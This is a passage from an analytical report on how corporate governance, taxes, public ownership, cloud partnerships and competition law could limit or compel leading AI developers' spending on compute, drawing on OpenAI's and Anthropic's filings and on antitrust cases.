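Most of Delaware's conditions concern control. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require precautions, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had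 to be from outside the company's board. The foundation also gets access to OpenAI's models, research and staff.

California's agreement has many of the same terms and adds more supervision. The foundation must approve changes to the company's mission and any sale of its material assets. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of mission or control, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. The safety committee may not consider competitive pressure, market timing or shareholder returns in its decisions.

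None of the conditions that Mowshowitz lists restricts spending on compute or requires OpenAI to pay out profits. The foundation must approve a sale of material assets, but the list has no similar rule for buying chips. The power to halt a release comes closest to a limit on reinvestment, because an unreleased model earns no revenue and a long halt could leave OpenAI with less to spend, unless investors made up the difference. OpenAI could still use the chips it already had to train the next model.

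It is uncertain how much the foundation will use these powers. Mowshowitz, who called the financial terms theft, was fairly pleased with the terms on control and thought they had real force. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the foundation's control illusory because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. When the deal closed, the boards of the foundation and the company had nearly the same members.

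### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI since the deal

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion over the company's move away from its original form. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Losing the case could have limited OpenAI's compute far more than the cap did. If OpenAI alone had been ordered to pay the full sum, it would have owed more than three times the cash it expects to burn in 2026.

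The new structure remains in place, and OpenAI can offer investors ordinary shares with no cap on their value. OpenAI should go public in 2027, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). If the sale valued the company at $1 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion, though the foundation's percentage will fall as OpenAI issues new shares to pay for growth.

### Anthropic's trust and its share sale

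Anthropic never capped its investors' returns, relying instead on a public purpose and an unusual method of choosing directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors could cite the second and third as reasons to refuse a chip purchase they thought reckless, but they could also cite the third as a reason to buy if they thought humanity needed Anthropic to stay ahead.

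The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to ensure that Anthropic keeps that balance. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic's performance, and they vote through a single special share that pays nothing. Before the offering, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). It now elects three directly. Other stockholders elect three more, and Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but only with the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

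Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot make everyday decisions for the directors or managers. If it disagreed with them, it would have to remove directors, and it might not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow down developing more capable models only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, so the trust seems unlikely to impose a spending limit on Anthropic alone.

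The main governance terms in the prospectus determine who chooses directors and what directors must consider. They don't cap investors' returns or compute. In loops' account of the charter before the offering, which omits dividends and other financial terms, there is no spending limit either. The trust had to receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. This notice gave the trust time to object through its directors, but neither action involves buying compute.

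Public investors have little power to demand payouts from Anthropic. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, describes them as supplying "capital, not control", and Mowshowitz titled one part of his commentary "There Will Be No Dividends". Anthropic can therefore keep both its earnings and the money it raised in November. It raised about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google.

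When Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed, it did not commit the money to any particular use. But it had written in its prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, that its ability to develop and deploy frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". After an earlier funding round in May, Anthropic had listed expanding compute among the uses for $65 billion of new money, along with safety research and product development. Much of the November money is very likely to go to compute as well, given how much Anthropic has already agreed to buy.

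Some of Anthropic's financing requires it to spend on compute. Broadcom accepts $42 billion in notes, a kind of debt, instead of cash rent for chips. Anthropic cannot draw this financing as cash or use it for anything else, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Interest, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt each quarter, so Anthropic can use the chips now and pay for them later.

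## Taxes and public stakes in AI companies

A government can take part of an AI company's profit without the company's consent. The 21% American corporate income tax takes very little from a company that spends its profit on chips, because expensing lets it deduct the chips' full price at once. But a company owes taxes on chips, data centres or tokens even in a year with no profit.

### Why a profit tax barely touches reinvested income

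In July 2025 Congress permanently restored full expensing. According to RSM's *The OBBBA restores and expands bonus depreciation*, it applies to property with a tax life of 20 years or less, which includes chips and servers but not most buildings. The first-year deduction was previously 40%, according to MUFG's *The OBBBA Made Permanent Changes to the US Tax Code* (2025), and earlier law would have cut it to zero in 2027, according to the National Law Review.

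The table applies two sets of rules to the hypothetical buyer, whose new chips arrive on the last day of the year. Each column's rules also applied when the firm bought its older chips.

| $ billions | Full first-year deduction | Price spread over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cash before tax and compute | 98 | 98 |
| Deduction for older chips | 0 | 20 |
| Deduction for new chips | 98 | 0 |
| Taxable profit | 0 | 78 |
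| Tax at 21% | 0 | 16.4 |
| Left to spend on chips | 98 | 81.6 |

Without expensing, the firm buys 17% fewer chips unless it borrows. The US schedule allows larger deductions in the early years than the even spread assumed here, so the actual difference would probably be smaller.

Expensing only postpones the tax, because a firm that has deducted the whole price of a chip has nothing left to deduct while the chip earns money. But the deductions for new chips can offset the income from old ones, so the firm can keep postponing the tax for as long as it buys more chips each year than the last.

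The effect on each purchase matters even more. Suppose a chip costs $100, brings in $130 a year later and is then worthless. Deducting the price saves the firm $21 of tax on its other income, so the firm has put in only $79. A year later it pays 21% tax on the $130 and keeps $102.70, which is 30% more than it put in. The tax doesn't change the firm's 30% return because the government, in effect, pays 21% of the price and receives 21% of the income.

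A higher tax rate doesn't change the return. At 50%, the firm puts in $50 and keeps $65, still a 30% gain. At 21% without expensing, it puts in the full $100, pays $6.30 in tax on the $30 profit and keeps $123.70, so its return falls to 23.7%. A profit tax therefore discourages chip purchases mainly when the firm has to wait for its deductions.

This reasoning assumes that the firm has other profits from which to deduct the cost of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic don't, and can only carry unused deductions forward. But the companies that rent chips to them may have large profits, and competition may lead these companies to pass on some of the tax saving in lower rents.

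In *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable. He also cites estimates that the effective federal rate was 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. These rates are low partly because of expensing and partly because companies can also deduct research and some of their employees' share awards.

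### Earlier taxes on exceptional and retained profits

Congress taxed exceptional profits during both world wars and the Korean War, to raise money and stop companies from profiting unduly from war. It let each company keep a normal profit, based on its capital or its earlier earnings, and taxed the rest. The top rate reached 80% in 1918 and 95% in 1944, but only 30% during the Korean War. If such a law exempted a profit of 8% on the hypothetical buyer's $100 billion of chips, a 90% rate would take $63 billion of its $78 billion profit, or nothing if the law allowed expensing.

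The effect of these taxes on investment is hard to determine. During the Second World War, the government decided who got scarce materials and paid for about two thirds of new industrial plant. It also let companies write off approved defence plants over five years, and at such high tax rates each dollar of deductions could save most of a dollar in tax. Industrial capacity grew enormously with this support, so its growth doesn't show that a 95% tax would be harmless in peacetime.

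The undistributed profits tax of 1936 to 1939 came closer to a tax on reinvestment. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to stop wealthy shareholders from avoiding personal income tax by leaving profits inside their companies. The original rates rose with the share of profit a company kept, from 7% on the first 10% to 27% on anything above 60%. These rates added up to 20.5% of profit after ordinary income tax for a company that kept everything, while a company that paid out all its profit owed nothing under the tax.

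Many companies responded by paying larger dividends. The economists Charles Calomiris and Glenn Hubbard, who studied the tax in *Internal Finance and Investment* (1995), reasoned that a company that kept most of its profit despite the high rates must have found outside money expensive. Investment depended on how much cash a company had in this group, but not at most other companies. This suggests that the tax mainly slowed companies with poor access to investors, a description that doesn't fit today's leading AI developers well.

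Business groups blamed the tax for the recession of 1937 and 1938, although tighter monetary policy and lower government spending probably mattered more. Congress cut the tax to at most 2.5% in 1938 and let it expire at the end of 1939. A modern version would also have to disallow expensing, or a developer could reduce its taxable profit to zero before the tax applied.

The accumulated earnings tax, which is still in force, takes 20% of the profits a company holds back to help its shareholders avoid income tax. It exempts profits kept for the reasonable needs of the business, including definite plans to expand, so a developer with signed contracts for chips should easily qualify for the exemption. There seems to be little evidence on how the tax affects investment, but if anything, it gives a company with idle cash a reason to spend it.

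### Taxing compute, tokens and AI profits

Members of Congress proposed several AI taxes in 2026. None has become law.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main terms | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Sen. Sanders | Half of each large AI company's shares | Introduced in June; no co-sponsors by September |
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | Sen. Warner | No expensing for AI data centres, unless they have a high environmental rating | Introduced in July |
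| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Reps. Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher; rates rise with unemployment above 5% | Introduced in August and sent to committee |
| Data centre white paper | Sen. Wyden | No expensing for new data centres, and a low single-digit tax on operators' receipts | Published in August |
| AI Horizon Fund bill | Sen. Kelly | Taxes on digital advertising, AI usage and AI firms' "excess profits" | Introduced in September; no co-sponsors that month |

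Warner's bill would change when companies pay tax more than how much they pay. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is well below Alphabet's capital spending in a single quarter. The bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but slightly reduce revenue from 2034, as companies claimed the deductions it had delayed.

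The delay would still make chips more expensive. If the hypothetical buyer had to deduct their price in equal parts over the next five years, and could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money, waiting would cost it about 5% of the price. If it could earn 30% a year, waiting would cost about 11%. Firms that could earn the most on their cash would lose the most, which is unusual for a tax change. But under Warner's bill, they could avoid the cost without buying fewer chips by getting a data centre certified as environmentally efficient.

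The token bill's sponsors want AI companies to pay for new jobs in areas such as housing and child care, and Casar adds in an op-ed in The American Prospect that the tax should slow job losses. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the revenue version would also cover some dealings between affiliated companies. A 3% tax on the hypothetical buyer's $140 billion of revenue would come to $4.2 billion, enough to reduce its chip purchases by about 4%. The firm could raise prices to recover some of this, but it would then probably sell less.

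A tax on sales might also lead a developer to use more of its chips for research, which is the opposite of what people worried about rapidly improving models want. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office, describes the token tax as a charge on tokens that companies sell. If the tax works that way, a developer would owe nothing on most tokens it used in its own research, and serving customers would become slightly less profitable by comparison.

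A tax on chips or data centre capacity would cover both uses. If the hypothetical buyer owed a 10% tax on every chip, its $98 billion would buy 9% fewer chips. It would also owe the tax on chips bought with borrowed money. Ramzanali's list of options includes taxes on computer equipment and tariffs or export fees on AI chips. Wyden's tax on receipts is close to a tax on compute if operators pass it on in rent. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use, which is also close to a tax on compute.

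Kelly's bill would bring back a tax on excess profits, but Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) notes that it depends on AI firms making high profits. Unless the tax disallowed expensing, a developer that reinvested all its profits could owe little under that part of the bill.

Some people in the industry support such taxes. In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to Axios that about 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models might go to the government for redistribution. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would pay a 10% token tax. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI instead suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", and taxes related to automated labour, as Fortune reported. Most of these would fall on profit, so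 they might not affect OpenAI's spending on chips for years.

### Public ownership of AI companies

A government can also take shares instead of cash. Under Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, large models or advanced robotics would issue new shares to the government until it held half of the company's shares. A fund would hold them, and a seven-member commission would vote them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), which criticises the plan as socialist, notes that a threshold based on receipts would cover companies that don't yet make a profit.

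Like a windfall clause paid in shares, the bill would leave a developer's cash untouched, but it would make raising money more expensive for the developer's other shareholders. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells $100 billion of new shares. Normally, the existing shareholders' stake would shrink by 9%. The bill would require the company to give the government an equal number of new shares, so the existing private shareholders' stake would shrink by 18%. This would matter most to developers like OpenAI that depend on outside money.

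The fund could also slow reinvestment by demanding dividends. The bill authorises it to pay out 5% of its market value each year, for direct payments to Americans and for needs such as health care and housing. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, puts the fund at $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion a year. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to raise this money. If it all came from dividends, the companies would have to pay their private shareholders another $350 billion. The $700 billion total is more than the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs expected a few of the largest American data centre companies to invest in 2026, according to Lautz and colleagues.

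Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. With half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder decision that needs a majority, and its representatives on company boards could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. They could oppose a chip purchase for those reasons, though the bill also requires them to protect the companies' finances. A later commission might prefer faster growth.

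The companies' own proposals are milder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance. By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). That stake would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation in Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026).

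Sanders's bill quotes Anthropic as proposing a sovereign wealth fund to "shape the sector's behavior and distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably". Shaping the sector's behavior would require voting rights or another form of influence. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, and his administration had already taken shares in Intel and IBM. But in June, Stan found no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in companies like OpenAI.

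### The objection that these taxes slow useful investment

Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, argue that taxing data centres would discourage valuable investment and drive some of it overseas. They say that most of the benefits of new technology go to people other than its inventors, so a country that taxes investment loses more than the investors do. They also warn that a low tax on receipts can be a very high tax on profit. For example, a 4% tax on receipts takes 40% of the profit of a firm with a 10% margin, and twice the profit of a firm with a 2% margin.

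They think existing taxes on companies, property and capital gains will capture unusually large returns anyway. Expensing makes this more plausible, because the government's postponed share of the income can grow along with the company. Policymakers who mainly want to share the gains could therefore keep expensing and raise the tax rate on profit, as long as they don't need the money soon. But workers who lose their jobs in the meantime can't wait for it, and the company could move its profits abroad before it stops growing.

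Ramzanali replies that the tax system already favours AI, through expensing, state exemptions and lighter taxes on capital than on wages. About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, so replacing workers with AI could shrink the tax base even while the economy grew. On this view, a tax on AI partly corrects the bias. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) go further in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, seeing a tax as the best way to secure the public's standing as a co-owner of AI.

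Small measures would probably do little damage. Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would reduce the long-run size of the economy by less than 0.05%. This small effect makes the bill easier to defend as a source of revenue, but also suggests it would do little to slow the leading developers. A tax high enough to slow them would give them a much stronger incentive to build abroad. President Trump has suggested a tax on overseas data centres, which could reduce that incentive if it covered the compute that American developers rent there.

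## Cloud deals and competition law

Competition authorities are more interested in whether an AI developer's rivals can get chips than in how much the developer can spend on them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent chips to developers they have invested in. A cloud company might keep scarce chips for the developer it partly owns, or a developer might reserve so much capacity that newcomers can't get started.

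Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until January 2025, wrote that new technologies can create healthy competition and that the agency must guard against tactics that block it. A Vanderbilt law professor told an FTC panel that the big cloud companies could copy smaller developers' ideas into their own products, reducing innovation overall. The FTC staff cited both in their summary of the agency's study of cloud partnerships.

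### What the FTC staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. It used its "6(b)" power, which lets it demand confidential information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied documents until September, and FTC staff published their findings a year after the orders in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff did not assess whether any of the deals were illegal. They also removed many names and numbers to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding describes.

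The sums in the table come from press reports and the companies' own announcements up to January 2025.

| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's promised spending on that company's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

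The staff called this arrangement circular spending. For example, suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $4 billion on the company's cloud. If providing the service costs the cloud company 60 cents per dollar of sales, its shares in the developer effectively cost it $2.4 billion. The cloud company also takes less risk than an ordinary investor. One of the cloud companies noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the data centres to someone else or use them itself.

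In each partnership, the cloud company got shares and, according to press reports that the staff cited, part of the developer's revenue. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. At least one developer could not release a model through its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud. In return, the developers got discounts, some much larger than those the cloud companies advertised to the public, and Microsoft built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI.

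Some evidence suggests that other developers could not get enough chips. Staff at one cloud company complained in internal documents that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that steep discounts were "driving hoarding behavior". In 2023 another internal document described a growing number of start-ups that the company could not serve, because they needed chips in bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts. These documents show that the shortage favoured large customers, but not that a cloud company refused chips to its partner's rivals. The FTC staff did not know whether the start-ups' position had improved since.

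The two Republican commissioners supported publication but objected to the part of the report about possible harm to competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) valued the detail on the deals but wanted the agency to act cautiously so that America would stay ahead in AI. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair a few days later, thought readers should skip the speculative part or treat it "with tremendous skepticism", according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*. His objection has some force, since the staff had evidence from only five companies and had not studied the whole market.

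### Which terms restrict compute and which compel spending on it

An exclusivity clause can limit a developer's compute, because the developer has to wait if its only supplier runs short. This seems to have happened to OpenAI. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity". In October 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers.

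A revenue share takes money that the developer could have spent on chips. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20%, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If the share applies to all of the $35 billion that OpenAI expects to earn in 2026, it comes to $7 billion, nearly seven times the cost of the 3% tax in Casar's bill. At that rate, the hypothetical buyer from earlier, with $140 billion of revenue, would pay $28 billion and could afford 29% fewer chips. None of the taxes now before Congress would reduce its purchases by nearly as much. But Microsoft can spend the money on data centres, including ones it rents to OpenAI, so total compute may not fall.

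Purchase commitments set a minimum rather than a limit on what a developer spends on compute, and the amounts have grown sharply since the FTC's study. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes each of its three main cloud suppliers a minimum payment, even if it leaves the capacity idle. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. The total is about forty times the $7 billion in the FTC's table, and would cover nearly seven years of Anthropic's compute costs at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so a late data centre would delay the spending.

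Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that though Anthropic is committed to buying compute, its customers can leave at any time, which could badly hurt its margins if demand slowed. The commitments also make it harder for Anthropic to slow down by choice. If its directors decided that the next model was too dangerous to train, the company would still have to pay for the chips and would probably look for another use for them.

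Some of these promises came alongside new investment. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest a combined total of up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The investment could cover at most half of that commitment. In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion and said it might add $20 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to 陆 (2026), *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. Most of the money for these purchases therefore has to come from customers or other investors.

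Other contracts are much easier to leave. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A developer that wanted to slow down would start by cancelling contracts like this one. SpaceX, which has its own AI business, could also use the clause to take the chips back.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement

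OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft began with strict exclusivity, and the companies have relaxed it step by step.

| Date | Where OpenAI could get compute | What OpenAI agreed to buy from Microsoft | Microsoft's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, reaffirmed in 2023 | Microsoft only | "Billions", by press reports | By 2024, a ban on AGI research and a cap on training |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | A new, large commitment of undisclosed size | No announced change |
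| October 2025 | Anywhere | A further $250 billion | Free to pursue AGI, with compute thresholds if it used OpenAI's technology |
| February 2026 | No change | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Anywhere, and OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud | No announced change | No announced change |

The January 2025 revision came with the announcement of Stargate, a data centre project that OpenAI planned with Oracle and SoftBank. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right too in October, when it agreed to OpenAI's new share structure. OpenAI (2025) announced this change and the $250 billion purchase in the same sentence, which suggests that Microsoft accepted a guaranteed sale in place of the right of first refusal.

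OpenAI then announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor, in February 2026. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In a joint statement that month, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said their agreement had not changed. OpenAI could buy compute from others, but Microsoft remained the only cloud host for one kind of access to OpenAI's models, where the service keeps no memory of earlier requests.

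Two months later they dropped that restriction too. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, is no longer exclusive. Microsoft will receive its revenue share through 2030, subject to a total cap that neither company has disclosed (Microsoft, 2026). The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Under the 2025 terms, they would have ended once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Willison, a programmer and blogger, has traced the earlier terms, which reportedly defined AGI as AI capable of earning about $100 billion in profit, whether or not it had actually earned the money.

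Microsoft is still a large supplier to OpenAI under the looser terms. 陆 reports that it received $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about twice the $11.9 billion it had paid into the company since 2019. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the next quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. These figures are revenue, from which Microsoft has to pay for the data centres.

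### A contract that capped Microsoft's training

Microsoft once accepted a compute ceiling, a limit on how much compute a developer may use, in its agreement with OpenAI. The agreement barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, measured in operations, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. The ban on AGI research would have lasted until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder describes in *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

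The companies' public statements support the outline of this account but not its details. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently, so an earlier restriction must have existed. Neither company has published the size of the old cap.

The October agreement replaced it with a weaker restriction. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before the expert panel confirms that AGI exists, the models must stay within compute thresholds. OpenAI described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. They do not apply to models that Microsoft builds without OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's April 2026 announcement does not mention the thresholds, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

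The old ceiling restricted the size of the models that Microsoft trained, but Microsoft could still buy unlimited chips to serve customers, including OpenAI. Even without the ceiling, Microsoft might have trained fewer large models than its rivals, since it already had access to OpenAI's. Executives at one of the cloud companies in the FTC's study agreed that it made no sense to pay for this kind of work twice. Still, Suleyman's remark and Microsoft's decision to form a superintelligence team within days of the new agreement suggest that the ceiling constrained Microsoft to some degree.

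The ceiling protected OpenAI from a competitor, and the two companies could remove it by agreement. OpenAI gave it up when it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. For a ceiling to last, the power to waive it would have to belong to a party that isn't trying to raise money.

### What competition authorities have decided

Merger law normally applies when one company gains control or influence over another, and much of the argument about AI partnerships has been over whether that happened. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed all three partnerships in the FTC's study. The lowest level of control that British law recognises is "material influence" over a company's policy.

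In September 2024 the CMA concluded that it could not investigate Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million threshold, and the two companies together did not have a large enough share of any British market. In November the CMA found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Both cloud companies held non-voting shares, and Anthropic still uses such shares mainly for its business partners.

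In March 2025, after reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year, the CMA found that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained actual control, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA noted that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for compute, and warned that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

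These decisions depended on legal tests of size and influence, so they are weak evidence that the partnerships are harmless. The sales test suits the AI industry particularly badly because a developer can receive billions of dollars to spend on chips well before it has many customers in any one country.

The US Justice Department came closest to breaking up one of the partnerships. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. That November, the department asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google as an investor would hurt its ability to compete. In March 2025 the department dropped the request, saying a ban on AI investments could have unintended consequences, and instead asked for advance notice of future investments. Mehta's September 2025 decision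 did not require Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search and AI apps and ordered Google to share some of its search data.

In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, which would bring extra duties towards customers and competitors. By June 2026, the CMA was examining whether Microsoft had "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for its conduct. The investigation concerns Microsoft's business software, though responses to it also raised questions about AI (Adshead 2026, *The £1,100 lock-in*). The FTC's reported inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic concerns risks to consumers (Deutscher 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*).

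China has gone further against Nvidia. In September 2025 its market regulator reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. One condition required Nvidia to supply Chinese customers on fair terms. Such a requirement would make more chips available to Chinese developers if the US government allowed Nvidia to sell them.

Circular financing was not the deciding issue in any of these cases, and investing in a customer is not automatically illegal. Anthropic's filings in the autumn of 2026 showed that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were still supplying it, on a far larger scale than when the authorities began their reviews.

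### When growth breaks the law

American law allows a company to become very large, but the Sherman Act makes it illegal to monopolise a market. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court said the government must prove that a company has monopoly power and that it acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than by growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell, which supplied 87% of the country's monitored fire and burglar alarm services, lost because it had bought its competitors and made agreements that kept others out of its markets.

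A developer that sells a better model and spends the income on chips looks more like the company the Court meant to protect. It is harder to say whether buying capacity can itself be a way to exclude rivals, and the two best-known decisions on that point conflict.

In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa, which made over 90% of America's new aluminium, was an illegal monopoly. Judge Learned Hand wrote that nothing had forced Alcoa to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". Each time demand grew, Alcoa already had the plant to meet it, so newcomers could never find their first customers. Hand did not require proof that Alcoa had sold below cost or mistreated anyone. He said a 90% share was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly not enough.

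The FTC took a different view in 1980, when it dismissed a case against the chemical company du Pont. Du Pont had found a cheaper way to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment for paint and paper. It refused to license the process and planned to build enough capacity to capture most future growth in demand, which would raise its share of the American market from about 30% to well over half. The commissioners accepted that the expansion would leave rivals less room to grow, but found it lawful because it was a reasonable response to expected demand and du Pont's lower costs. They also found that du Pont had not priced below cost to drive others out.

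The hypothetical buyer, which owns $100 billion of chips and buys $98 billion more in a year, is doubling its capacity almost exactly as Hand described, but it would probably win even under his reasoning. No developer has close to 90% of the market for AI models, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects that no single model will dominate. In addition, Anthropic is buying chips because it can't serve all the customers it already has, whereas Alcoa built plants before the customers arrived.

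The case would be harder to decide if one developer had nearly all the sales and ordered chips years ahead of any plausible demand. A court that followed *Alcoa* might condemn this. A court that followed *du Pont* would ask how much the developer had expected to sell and whether the extra chips lowered its costs. Most modern judges would lean towards *du Pont* because they are reluctant to punish a firm for expanding output. Both tests are harder to apply to chips used for training, which serves no customers yet. The developer would describe training as research, which judges rarely want to limit.

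Rivals could also argue that the developer was buying chips only to keep them from others. The Supreme Court made such claims hard to win in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a case about a timber company that allegedly bid up the price of logs. The plaintiff must show that the buyer paid so much for its inputs that it sold its own products at a loss, and that it was likely to recover the loss later through its power as a buyer. A developer that earns $2 for each dollar of compute would easily defeat such a claim, but one that sells below cost while it grows might be more vulnerable.

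Competition law is better suited to challenging partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers than developers' purchases of computing power. The Clayton Act prohibits buying shares in a company when the purchase may substantially lessen competition, and the government does not have to prove a monopoly first. Courts can also strike down exclusive contracts that shut competitors out of a large part of a market. These laws could apply to Amazon's stake in Anthropic or to a deal that reserved most of the world's new chips for one developer. They do not stop a developer from spending its own earnings with any supplier it chooses.

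### Would breaking up a partnership slow the leader?

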